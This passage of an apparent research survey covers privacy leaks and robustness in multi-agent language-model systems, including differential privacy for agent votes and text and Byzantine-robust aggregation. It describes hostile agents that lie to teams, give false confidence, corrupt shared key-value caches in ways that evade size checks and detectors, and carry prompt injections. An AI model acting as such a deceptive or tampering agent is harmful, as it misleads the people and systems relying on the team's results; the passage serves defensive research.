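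Pooling may not be necessary either. When a single agent drew several votes from its own model and blocked the request if any vote was against it, the average of the two percentages was 78.7% on Qwen3-32B (78.4% with pooling) and 76.9% on Gemini-2.5-pro (79.8% with pooling). On these two models, pooling mainly reduced wrong refusals. GPT-5 had its best average, 78.0%, when it reasoned with the list and past questions and didn't vote. However, Patil and colleagues describe the history only as past queries, so a lone agent may have seen questions that the attacker put to other agents, in which case its defence also relied on some sharing.

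Every defence except plain reasoning also depended on a list of sensitive combinations. A company might be able to write such a list for its own databases, but a clinic would find it much harder because it doesn't know which records the insurer and the specialist hold.

### Looking for the same leaks in ordinary work

Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for this kind of inference among agents doing ordinary work and didn't find any. They took 485 scenarios from AgentLeak, followed one protected value in each, and checked whether anyone could work out the value from text that didn't state it. A language model judged each case, and the researchers reviewed by hand every case it flagged.

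| Evidence available | Cases tested | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 2,954 | 22 | 0 |
| Two channels together | 3,195 | 25 | 0 |
| Two agents' combined information | 172,949 | 503 | 0 |

Of the 503 flagged agent pairs, 443 contained no evidence of the true value. In the other 60, one agent already had the value word for word, so no inference was needed.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested whether a secret could show in the agents' behaviour, such as how many tools the agents called. They used a classifier to try to distinguish pairs of runs that were identical except for the secret. Its accuracy peaked at 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, and they attribute even this difference to the order in which they generated the runs.

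These results don't contradict those of Patil and colleagues, who designed secrets that could be pieced together from fragments and gave the attacker a plan for collecting the fragments. In the AgentLeak scenarios, agents were doing routine tasks, and the unauthorised recipient only read what arrived. Many of the protected values were account numbers or dates of birth, which a reader could hardly deduce from other facts, whereas a diagnosis is much easier to infer.

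What the recipient already knows also affects whether a message keeps a record private. Ogundoyin and Ikram assumed the recipient had only the information in the scenario, but an insurer has years of claims. The woman with the frozen shoulder was identifiable only because the specialist network already had files on her. Their test also checked whether the recipient could recover the value itself, so it might not have counted evidence that narrowed 20,000 people down to four.

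The zeros are also less certain than the sample size implies. The researchers reviewed only flagged cases, so they would have missed any inference that the judge missed. The 172,949 pairs come from at most 485 scenarios, so they are far from independent. If each scenario counts as one trial, zero cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Direct disclosure was still far more common, so a designer whose agents do ordinary work should probably deal with that first.

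### How direct disclosures spread

Ogundoyin and Ikram added unauthorised agents to these scenarios. A protected value reached one of them in 34.4% to 38.6% of scenarios in a star network of one coordinator and six workers, 43.1% to 47.8% in groups of four to ten agents that could all contact each other, and 49.9% to 52.2% in a hierarchy of seven agents. This ranking didn't hold for every model or software framework, so a hierarchy isn't necessarily the worst choice.

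In the prototype, the clinic's information can similarly reach the specialist through the insurer. The clinic must rely on the insurer's agent to leave out the token, and the prototype's only safeguard is a written instruction to that agent.

Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, worked about as well for the added agents as it had overall. It left 25.1% to 26.9% of the protected values readable in the messages and memory reads directed at those agents. Presidio, an open-source tool that detects and deletes standard kinds of personal data, left 34.2% to 35.8%. RECONS did worst on the arguments that agents passed to tools, where it left 43.9% of forbidden values exposed. It often failed to detect values there, and a tool call doesn't show which agent will eventually read the result.

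They also tried a stricter rule, which withheld a value from a permitted recipient if that recipient could pass it on to someone without permission. They left it out because it would have blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures in their development data, where agents never used many of the routes available to them. In the prototype, the rule could stop the clinic from sending the insurer anything that the specialist wasn't allowed to see, even if the insurer's agent never forwarded it.

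When RECONS hides a name or an address, it does what the clinic does and replaces the value with a keyed pseudonym that stays constant. Later agents can then tell that two messages concern the same person, which they may need for their work, but so can anyone who reads both. Ogundoyin and Ikram didn't study inference across separate sessions, and Vaughan and Vaughan ran no privacy tests, so it remains unknown how much an insurer could learn from a year of such messages about one patient.

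## Private voting: adding noise to what agents report

Filtering and shortening messages, as described so far, puts no firm limit on what a reader can learn from them. Differential privacy sets such a limit, even over a year of messages, by adding random noise. Noise is hard to add to a sentence, though it is easy to add to a number.

Votes are the easiest reports to make private, because when agents choose among fixed answers, a program can count the choices and add noise to the counts before anyone sees them. This works very well for a hundred interchangeable agents, but badly for four specialists that work through a problem in conversation.

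### Voting with private examples

The method comes from research on in-context learning. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, consider a hospital that puts clinical records into a model's prompt as worked examples, and a user who tries to trick the model into repeating them. Their method, DP-ICL, handles each question in four steps:

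1. Draw a random sample of the private examples and divide it into groups that don't overlap.
2. Put each group into its own prompt, together with the question.
3. Run the model once per prompt and collect the answers.
4. Count the answers, add random noise to every count, and release only the answer with the highest noisy count.

Each example belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote, and the noise is large enough to hide that change. A record that makes the model say something strange wastes its group's vote but never reaches the user.

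The 2023 tests used GPT-3 Babbage, a hundredth the size of the largest GPT-3 model. Each question went to ten groups of four examples, and the stated ε is the total for 10,000 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | No examples | Vote, ε = 1 | Vote, ε = 3 | Vote without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 86.58 | 91.97 | 92.83 | 92.87 |
| Topic of news articles | 52.60 | 75.49 | 81.00 | 82.22 |
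| Type of question | 23.00 | 24.48 | 26.36 | 26.32 |

The noise had almost no effect on scores at ε = 3. At ε = 1 it lowered scores on news articles by nearly seven points, though the examples still helped a great deal. On the third task, the examples barely helped with or without noise.

Ten voters are very few for such a strong guarantee. They were enough because each question used only about 40 examples, drawn at random from as many as 8,000, so any given example was used for roughly one question in 200. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) points out that a system that always retrieves the most relevant examples doesn't get this benefit from random sampling, and that its privacy loss can grow quickly after only a few answers. A team in which the same agents answer every question has the same problem.

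### A hundred agents and four agents

Now suppose that each agent holds its own data and casts one vote. Changing one agent's data can take a vote from one option and give it to another, so two counts change by one each. Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink exponentially. To hide a total change of 2 at level ε, its scale b must be 2/ε. If there are two options and one leads by d votes, the noise reverses the result with probability

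P = ¼ · e^(−d/b) · (2 + d/b)

At ε = 1, the noise scale b is 2. A 70 to 30 vote has a lead d of 40, so d/b is 20 and the probability that noise reverses the result is about one in 100 million. A 3 to 1 vote has a lead of 2, so d/b is 1 and the probability is about 28%.

| Vote | Reversed at ε = 1 | Reversed at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 1 in 100 million | 14% |
| 7 to 3 | 14% | 45% |
| 4 to 0 | 14% | 45% |
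| 3 to 1 | 28% | 48% |

With ε at 1, the noise gives even a unanimous team of four the wrong result one time in seven. Reducing the error rate on a 3 to 1 vote to 1% would require raising ε to about 5.2, and some outcomes could then be 180 times as likely with an agent's data as without it. With ε still at 1, a 1% error rate would require a lead of 11 votes, which is more than a team of four can have.

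Experiments show the same effect. In *Private PoEtry*, Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues (2026) gave each private example its own prompt and vote, with ε = 4 per answer. With eight examples, the noisy vote classified 65.5% of news articles correctly, compared with 65.4% for a model given no examples. On two other tasks, the vote scored 16 and 25 points lower than the model with no examples. With 25 examples, its accuracy on news articles rose to 85.3%.

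They also found a way to use more of the information from a small group. A vote discards the model's uncertainty, since an answer counts as one vote whether the model is 60% or 99% sure of it. Their method instead takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each option under each prompt, clips it, and adds up the results for each option. It then chooses an option at random, weighted towards the highest total. With eight examples and ε = 4, it classified 86.3% of news articles correctly, about one percentage point less than ordinary prompting without privacy.

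So counting votes understates how well small groups can do, but they still do poorly under stricter privacy. In a task where the model had to learn invented names for images, the new method at ε = 1 scored 35.1% with four examples and 78.7% with 20. With four examples and no noise, it scored 82.6%, while a model with no examples scored 20%. The method also needs the model's probabilities, so an agent that reports only text can't use it.

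The noise does protect the examples. Romijnders and colleagues tried to tell from the model's probabilities whether a particular example had been in the prompt. On arithmetic problems, their attack scored 93.9 without noise and 53.5 with noise at ε = 1, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

### From fixed answers to free text

Voting on whole sentences fails because hardly any two answers are identical, so almost every answer would get exactly one vote. Wu and colleagues note that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000¹⁰⁰ different 100-token texts. The groups could vote on each token in turn, but a 100-token text would require 100 votes, and each vote adds to the privacy loss.

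They therefore tried two ways of turning text into a form a program can count or average. The first converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the embeddings and adds noise. A model that has seen no private data writes a set of candidate answers, and the system releases the candidate closest to the noisy average. The second counts the words in all the answers, privately selects the most frequent ones, and asks a model to write an answer that uses them.

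The keyword method worked better than the embedding method. On questions about scanned documents, with 100 groups and ε = 1, it scored 59.9 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The model scored 19.1 without examples and 50.7 with one private example and no protection. Words that many groups agree on are apparently more reliable than any single answer. The embedding method scored only 37.8, and hardly more without noise, partly because the candidate answers were poor. On the harder task of summarising chats, the best keyword method scored 40.0, compared with 35.3 without examples and 43.3 without protection, so it kept a little over half of the benefit of the examples.

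Neither method passes on what an agent wrote. A sentence written from keywords such as "patient", "penicillin" and "allergy" could say that the patient has the allergy or that she doesn't.

### Longer private texts

Newer systems do write token by token, but spend less privacy on each token. The best-developed example is *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025). For every token, the model scores the possible continuations once without private text and once with each of several private documents. The program measures how far each document shifts the scores, clips the shifts, and adds their average to the scores from the run without private text. It then chooses a token at random according to the result, and this random choice serves as the noise. The privacy cost of a whole text is

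ρ = T · C² / (2 · B² · τ²)

where T is the number of tokens, C the clipping limit, B the number of private documents and τ the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. ρ is another measure of privacy loss, which one can convert to ε. Doubling the length of the text doubles ρ, while doubling the number of documents divides it by four. With 4 documents instead of 100, the same guarantee would need a clipping limit 25 times smaller, and the documents would have little influence on the text.

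Vinod and colleagues generated synthetic hospital discharge summaries of up to 500 tokens. They measured quality with MAUVE, a score out of 100 for how closely a collection of texts resembles real ones. A model that saw no private text scored 68.6. The method scored about 71 to 74 at ε = 10 with 7 to 15 private documents per text, but 66.9 at ε = 1 with seven, so the private documents gave no benefit at the stricter setting. The models were small, and larger ones may do better. However, the task was also easier than an agent's, because a synthetic summary only has to look like a typical record, while an agent's message has to be true of a particular patient.

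*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case because it protects private passages in a single document. A tagging program marks the passages, and the model predicts each next token with and without them. The system mixes the two predictions, giving the one made with the private passages only as much weight as the privacy limit permits. The researchers tested this on court cases by asking the model to paraphrase them. In the table, lower perplexity means the system's predictions stayed closer to the original document. The attacker had to pick the hidden passage from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

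| Method | Perplexity | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Paraphrase with private passages removed | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.459 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.426 | 29.3% |

DP-Fusion was therefore little better than deleting the passages. Its ε ranged from 16 to 66, and even at ε = 16 the formal guarantee allows some outcomes to be almost nine million times as likely with the private passage as without it. The attacks succeeded far less often than the guarantee allows, so the actual protection was much stronger. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger advantage over deletion in documents with more private passages. Like a filter, DP-Fusion can protect only the passages that the tagger marks, and the standard tagger they tried missed 3.9% of the private passages.

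Other recent systems avoid adding noise to individual tokens. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) adds it to the model's internal activations, because one image can take hundreds of tokens and would soon exhaust a privacy budget that counts each one. *DP-MIND* (2026) adds noise to long texts in chunks and carries a compact memory from one chunk to the next. In its tests, answers remained useful at around a million tokens.

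### What a conversation costs

A message costs more privacy the longer it is. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, prove that if one record can change the score of any token by at most Δ, a message of L tokens at temperature τ has

ε ≤ (2Δ / τ) · L

If each token adds 0.1 to ε, a ten-token reply has ε = 1 and a hundred-token reply has ε = 10. Ordinary models have no useful built-in limit Δ, so systems such as InvisibleInk have to clip the scores.

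Privacy loss adds up over rounds in the same way. Ten votes at ε = 1 can total ε = 10 by simple addition, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. To keep the total at 1, each vote can use only ε = 0.1. Even the 70 to 30 vote then gives the wrong result 14% of the time (see the table of votes above), and a 3 to 1 vote is close to a coin toss. A thousand agents voting 700 to 300 would restore the original accuracy. With Gaussian noise, privacy loss grows more slowly over many rounds, but this would reduce the 14% only to about 10%.

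There are more refined ways to add up the costs, but they help mainly when there are many cheap rounds. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026), which adds noise to the offers that agents make when they bargain, uses the bound

ε(total) ≤ √(2T · ln(1/δ)) · ε₀ + T · ε₀²

for T rounds that cost ε₀ each. With δ at one in 100,000, this can't beat simple addition until there are more than 23 rounds. For ten rounds at ε₀ = 1 it gives 25 instead of 10. The negotiating agents have a further problem, because their noise shrinks to zero as the deadline approaches and the cost of the last rounds grows without limit. No way of adding up the costs can fix that.

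Repetition also weakens protection in practice. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, simulated a medical service that repeatedly asks a patient's agent for the same values. When the agent added fresh noise each time, the service could average out the noise, and its error in reconstructing the values fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after 16. Reporting related values causes the same leak, because a separately noised body mass index gives the service more information about a height it has already received with noise.

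The remedy is to add noise to each basic value once, store the result, and compute everything else from the stored copy. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, further requests then reveal nothing new about the private data, as long as nobody consults that data again. However, the method covers only numerical values, and it assumes that a program has already found every sensitive one. It also cannot help an agent that has to consult its records again because the conversation has moved on.

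Agents could also reuse synthetic examples in every later conversation without further privacy loss. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (2023) generated such examples from private ones at ε = 1. In one test, a model scored 50.7% with four of them, 50.6% without any privacy protection, and 35.4% with no examples.

A strict privacy budget allows very little new text. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) gives a sample budget for an assistant that learns from its user's history. The assistant writes four candidate prompts and may make at most eight private calls to the model for each, including failed attempts, at ε = 0.025 per call. The 32 calls use 0.8, choosing among the candidates uses 0.3, and two readings of the user's memory use 0.5, for a total of 1.6. Most of this goes to writing and choosing among four prompts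 of at most eight tokens each. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, lists accounting for privacy loss over a whole session as an open problem.

Designers can also use a disclosure budget without differential privacy. In *PlanTwin* (2026), each field that an agent discloses about an object uses a set amount of that object's budget τ, and a gatekeeper program refuses further disclosures once the budget runs out. If these amounts are right, at least N · e^(−τ) of N possible objects still fit what the recipient has seen. For the woman with the frozen shoulder, a budget of 5.3 would leave at least 100 possible patients among the specialist network's 20,000 files. But the clinic can't set the right amounts without knowing those files.

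### What a specialist knows

Differential privacy doesn't work for a team of specialists, even with better algorithms, because its definition limits how much any one agent's data can affect the result. At ε = 1, one agent's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7. Suppose that only one agent knows about a patient's penicillin allergy, and that without its records the team would happen to avoid penicillin in 1% of cases. With those records, the team may avoid it in at most 2.7% of cases, so a team that reliably acted on the warning would break the guarantee.

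One way around this is to protect individual patients instead of whole agents. A hospital with 10,000 patients could divide its records into groups, hold a noisy vote within its own system, and send only the winning answer to its partners. The partners would learn which treatment usually works for such patients, and no outside server would handle the records. This method suits questions about patients in general, but not a coverage request for one patient.

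### Whether noisy answers drift

Li and colleagues give another reason for leaving differential privacy out of PFedMA. They argue that noise in one answer carries over into later rounds, making the meaning drift and the reasoning inconsistent. This is plausible, since each round of PFedMA builds on the previous one. But none of the six systems they compared with PFedMA adds noise to its answers, so their experiments don't test the claim.

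Nobody appears to have measured this drift directly. The closest evidence is in *LCGuard* (2026), which studies agents that share internal model state instead of text. It reports that adding noise to the shared state often made agents less accurate and less helpful, but it doesn't show that errors grow from round to round.

For votes, we can at least calculate how often noise reverses the result. If four agents vote 3 to 1 in each of ten rounds, with ε = 1 per round, the chance that noise never reverses a result is 0.72¹⁰, or about 4%. The final answer could be right more often than that, because a later round may correct an earlier mistake. A proper test would compare the same team with noise in every round and with noise only in the last round, at the same total ε.

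### Sums that nobody has to read

In the voting calculation, a trusted party counts the real votes and then adds the noise. Without such a party, each agent can randomise its own vote. At ε = 1 with two options, it reports its real choice 73% of the time and the other option 27% of the time. A 70 to 30 vote then comes out wrong about 2% of the time, instead of once in 100 million times.

Secure aggregation avoids most of that loss, as it does in federated learning. Each agent writes its vote as a 1 for its choice and a 0 for every other option, adds a small share of the noise, and masks the result. The server sees only the noisy totals. The same approach works for anything that can be added up, such as agents' scores for an answer. If several companies' agents use the same booking tool, each can submit masked counts of its attempts and successes, and the server might learn that 410 of 500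 attempts succeeded without learning whose agents failed.

*SecPE* (2025) also keeps the totals secret. The server runs a model on several encrypted versions of a user's question, adds up the encrypted scores and finds the winning answer without decrypting anything. The user receives only that answer, because the scores might reveal more about the data and the model.

Prose can't be combined in this way, because adding the letters of two texts produces nonsense. If A is 1, B is 2 and so on, the sum of "knee" and "back" is "mohp". To merge two reports, a person or a model has to read both, which masking prevents. Wu and colleagues' two methods for free text avoid the problem because they rely on sums, so a server could in principle compute their word counts or average embeddings from masked numbers. InvisibleInk also averages scores for each token, but a text of 500 tokens would need 500 masked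 sums, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens each client would have to send 16 million numbers.

Even if a server could merge reports without reading them, whoever received the result could still learn private details from it. A sum of a hundred numbers usually makes each contribution hard to recover, but a merged report can repeat one patient's rare diagnosis word for word.

Masks also hide dishonest votes. A masked vote of 1,000 looks like any other random number, so one agent could outvote the other 99 unless the protocol makes each agent prove that its vote is a 0 or a 1.

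## Malicious agents: robust aggregation applied to messages

Federated-learning researchers use the term Byzantine for participants that send false data, through a fault or on purpose. An agent that adds a thousand votes to a masked total is one example. The standard defence is robust aggregation, which limits a minority's effect on the result. It transfers well to teams in which several agents could each answer the same question, but it works badly when every agent holds different evidence, which isolation tends to cause.

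### Rules that withstand a hostile client

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates, including federated averaging, tolerates even one Byzantine participant. Suppose four honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for some parameter, and a hostile client sends 10. The mean is 2.16, more than ten times the honest average of 0.2, and a larger false number would move it further.

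| Rule | How it combines the updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds them and divides by their number | 2.16 |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter | 0.2 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest | 0.23 |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates | 0.2 |
| Krum | Picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours | 0.2 |

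The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while the geometric median and Krum compare whole updates. Krum, which Blanchard and his co-authors proposed, gives each update the score

score(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to update i. Here n is the number of updates and f is the largest number that may be hostile. With n = 5 and f = 1, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. An update of 0.2 scores 0.01, the hostile update scores about 190, and Krum selects the lowest score.

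All these rules need an honest majority, and some need more. According to *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 updates, and a trimmed mean must drop at least f values from each end.

### The assumption that honest updates are similar

Each rule treats an update as suspicious if it is far from the others. That makes sense when the clients have similar data, because their honest updates then lie close together. But suppose the fifth client is a children's hospital, and its honest update is 1.0 because its patients differ from the other clients' patients. The median is still 0.2, so the shared model learns almost nothing about children.

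Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, warn that removing outliers can make the model worse when clients' data differ. They also show how the guarantee depends on the spread of the honest updates. Let r be the radius of the smallest ball that contains all of them. For an aggregation rule with constant c, the result y and the honest average h satisfy

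‖y − h‖ ≤ (c + 1) · r

The best rule they give has c below √2 if most clients are honest. When the honest values run from 0.1 to 0.3, r is 0.1 and the result is within about 0.24 of their average. When they run from 0.1 to 1.0, r is 0.45 and the limit grows to about 1.1, which is more than the 0.9 between the lowest and highest honest values.

*SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that when honest updates form several clusters, the geometric median can settle on a compromise that suits no client, and Krum may even select a malicious update placed in the middle. Federated learning researchers have developed rules for such differences, but agents with different roles may have much less in common than clients training the same model.

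### A panel of evaluators

The most direct transfer is DecentLLMs, a system that Jo and Park (2025) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. Worker agents answer a question independently, and evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. For each answer, the system takes the geometric median of these five-number evaluations, rather than of the texts themselves, and it selects the answer with the best result.

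On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a design in which two thirds of the agents must approve a leader's answer and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. However, Jo and Park didn't run complete versions of the other two designs. They assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third or halfway down the list, which probably explains much of the difference.

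They tested resistance to attack on a single question, with eight honest evaluators and a varying number of hostile ones that gave full marks to a malicious worker's answer and zero to all the others. The system still selected a correct answer with six hostile evaluators, but with seven it selected the malicious one, even though the honest evaluators still outnumbered them.

Jo and Park note that the method becomes vulnerable when honest evaluators disagree widely. For example, if each evaluator gives a single score and nearly half the scores are false 100s, the median is close to the highest honest score. This does little harm if the honest scores run from 10 to 20, but a lot if they run from 10 to 90. In the test, honest evaluators gave one correct answer anything from 19 to 100 points, and it ranked below an incorrect answer. The malicious answers were easier to judge because they contained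 advertisements and altered numbers.

### Agents that score one another

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, do without a separate panel. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent answers a question and then improves its answer over several rounds:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with.
2. It uses its own model to score the neighbours' answers and its own from 0 to 1.
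3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It rewrites its answer using the rest.

F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours an agent should be able to withstand. Suppose F is 2, an agent gives its own answer a score of 0.7, and its neighbours' answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The agent discards the two lowest-scoring answers and keeps the one that scored 0.6, although it also scored below the agent's own.

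The receiver does the scoring because a hostile sender can lie about its confidence. PFedMA's server also scores clients' answers itself. Lee and colleagues compared their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, with CP-WBFT, which relies on the confidence agents report, and had the hostile agents always report 100%. In one test, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem from a mathematics competition on their own. After they exchanged answers with three hostile agents, their accuracy was 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with CP-WBFT.

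The method prevented a collapse, but the strong agents would have done better alone. In another competition test, with smaller models, the stronger agents' accuracy fell from 74–78% to 67–70%. Weaker agents usually gained from the exchange. On 100 problems from the MATH test set, their accuracy rose from 22–26% to 26–38%.

The method also depends on how the agents are connected. If only one link joins two groups, and an agent at one end discards the message from the other, the groups can no longer correct each other. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Every agent can then discard F messages without splitting the network.

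This requirement conflicts with isolation, since every extra link is another route through which private data could leak. In the clinic prototype described earlier, the clinic's agent communicates only with the insurer's, so discarding even one neighbour's message would leave it with no outside information.

Lee and colleagues tested only questions with one verifiable answer, and they acknowledge that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers from its neighbours. Their hostile agents used only one tactic, submitting a weaker model's answers with false confidence.

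### Agreement on a single number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a simpler task that separates the effect of hostile agents from the difficulty of judging text. Each agent received a starting number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on one number. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. A run succeeded if the group voted to stop when all the honest agents had the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

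Without an attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Mentioning that hostile agents might be present was enough to lower Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

When Berdoz and colleagues added a single Byzantine agent to eight honest ones, the success rate fell sharply. Most runs reached the 50-round limit without an agreement, and the attacker rarely got the group to settle on a bad number. Guarantees for robust aggregation limit how far an attacker can move a result, but they don't help when the agents fail to agree on one.

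Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, got much better results by having an ordinary program remove the highest and lowest of the other agents' numbers, as in a trimmed mean, before an agent reads them. They used 15 honest agents running a small Llama model. In one test, with ten runs per configuration, the program removed six numbers from each end regardless of how many attackers there were.

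| Hostile agents | Agreement without trimming | Agreement with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Trimming helped even without an attacker, since it left the agents with a narrower range of numbers. The test was easier than the one by Berdoz and colleagues, because any shared number counted as success. The attackers also pushed towards the ends of the range, where trimming is certain to catch them. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed within the honest range could get past the filter. Still, the rule from federated learning transferred almost unchanged here, because the messages were numbers and no number was better than another.

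### Tampering with shared internal state

Agents can also share a model's internal state instead of text. As a language model processes text, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token at each layer and stores them in a key-value cache. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to draw information from them. If an agent sends its cache to another agent, the recipient can continue from where the sender stopped without seeing the original text.

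Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested this with specialists that each held part of the evidence for a question. Every specialist sent a coordinator its cache and a short written statement. On 65 problems, a team running Qwen3-4B answered 33.8% correctly with caches and 23.1% with text alone. On 7,405 questions from another test, the figures were 45.0% and 24.4%. The caches averaged about 279 megabytes per problem in the 65-problem test. They covered each specialist's whole prompt, including its private evidence, and Brito and Baquero didn't measure how much of the prompt the coordinator could recover.

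They then made one specialist malicious. The table gives the percentage of problems the team answered correctly, which was 32.3% without tampering. A dash means they report no result for that combination.

| What the malicious specialist did | No defence | Check of written statements | Check of the cache's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a wrong answer | 23.1 | 20.0 | – |
| Replaced part of its cache with random numbers | 0.0 | 15.4 | 33.8 |
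| Enlarged those numbers eightfold | 0.0 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Altered them while keeping their size normal | 7.7 | – | 7.7 |

Checking the written statements helped little, because a specialist can write a plausible statement while sending a corrupted cache. When the malicious specialist argued for a wrong answer, the check removed its contribution in 33 of 65 cases but also removed 89 honest ones, and accuracy fell further.

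The size check is a form of robust aggregation that compares the magnitude of each specialist's numbers with that of its peers' numbers and rejects at most one specialist. It caught every case of random or enlarged numbers without rejecting an honest specialist, probably because specialists with different evidence still produce numbers of similar size. But it missed every attack that kept the size normal. A trained detector did no better once the attack took it into account. The team answered 9.2% of problems correctly with the detector, compared with 10.8% when the researchers dropped specialists at random.

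The most reliable defence was a cryptographic seal made with a keyed hash, like the clinic's patient tokens. The seal lets the coordinator check that a cache is the one the specialist sent. The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. When the coordinator dropped one specialist's cache after a failed check, the team still answered 33.8% of problems correctly. But the seal can't detect false information from a specialist, or a cache that the specialist corrupted before sealing it.

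### When the honest agent is the outlier

According to Brito and Baquero, the main obstacle to applying robust aggregation to agents' messages is that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw information the others didn't. Unusual data can also produce unusual updates in federated learning, but when evidence is divided among agents, unusual answers are often the reason for consulting several of them.

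Suppose five medical agents rate amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a patient with pneumonia. One has read the scan, another the blood tests, a third the heart records and a fourth the hospital's treatment guidelines. These four rate the drug 9, 9, 8 and 9 out of 10. Only the fifth has the allergy record, which lists a severe reaction to penicillin, and it rates the drug 0. The median is 9, the trimmed mean is 8.7 and Krum picks a 9, so under any of these rules the system would recommend a drug that could kill the patient.

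Better statistics wouldn't help, because a hostile agent trying to deny the patient treatment would also send a 0. Letting any agent veto a drug would protect this patient, but a single hostile agent could then block every treatment. Differential privacy had a similar problem with an allergy that only one agent knew about. Robust aggregation and differential privacy both limit how much one participant can change the result, whether or not that participant is right.

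Teams of language models can also overrule a well-informed member without any formal rule. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, had an automated auditor examine 14,400 cases from six medical systems. In 5.11% of cases, a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view. In 28.76%, the auditor found that the system reached its final decision by giving too much weight to an agent's role or authority instead of checking the evidence.

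Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave one of four agents expert information about which supplies matter most after a crash on the Moon. The team's ranking had 78.7% more error than the expert's own, and 81.8% more when the other agents knew who the expert was. The non-experts tended to propose compromises instead of deferring to the expert. Because of the same habit, an agent instructed to ruin the ranking did little damage. These tests used older, small models, but they show the trade-off between using expertise and resisting sabotage.

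A lying agent does far more damage when no other agent has the evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents, running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, partial views of a story in which people move an object, and asked where it ended up. A majority of the four agents other than a key witness found the right place in 72.5% of runs when all the agents were honest, and in 14.2% when the witness lied. Honest agents kept repeating the false testimony after the liar left the discussion. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on a wrong place, but no more likely to find the right one.

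The two experiments are consistent, because every agent in the Moon exercise could judge the supplies from general knowledge and so had some basis for resisting a saboteur, while agents in the stories often had to rely on the witness. Robust aggregation similarly needs several agents that can judge the same thing independently. It suits three agents that read the same scan, or a panel that scores the same answers, particularly if they report numbers. A hospital that used it for the allergy would have to give the record to several agents, which isolation is meant to avoid.

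A system could also examine the reasons for a disagreement instead of counting votes. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses a small classifier to decide when to overturn a majority, based largely on statistical patterns in the agents' debate. This improved results on all six datasets, whereas using a language model as the judge made them slightly worse. But patterns in a debate can't establish whether a patient has an allergy. A safer design would treat the lone 0 as a reason to stop and have a doctor check the record.

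### Messages that instruct their reader

A hostile message can contain a prompt injection, which may change how the recipient handles all the other messages, including the honest ones. In federated learning, by contrast, the server puts updates into a fixed formula, so even an absurd update can't make it compute a mean instead of a median.

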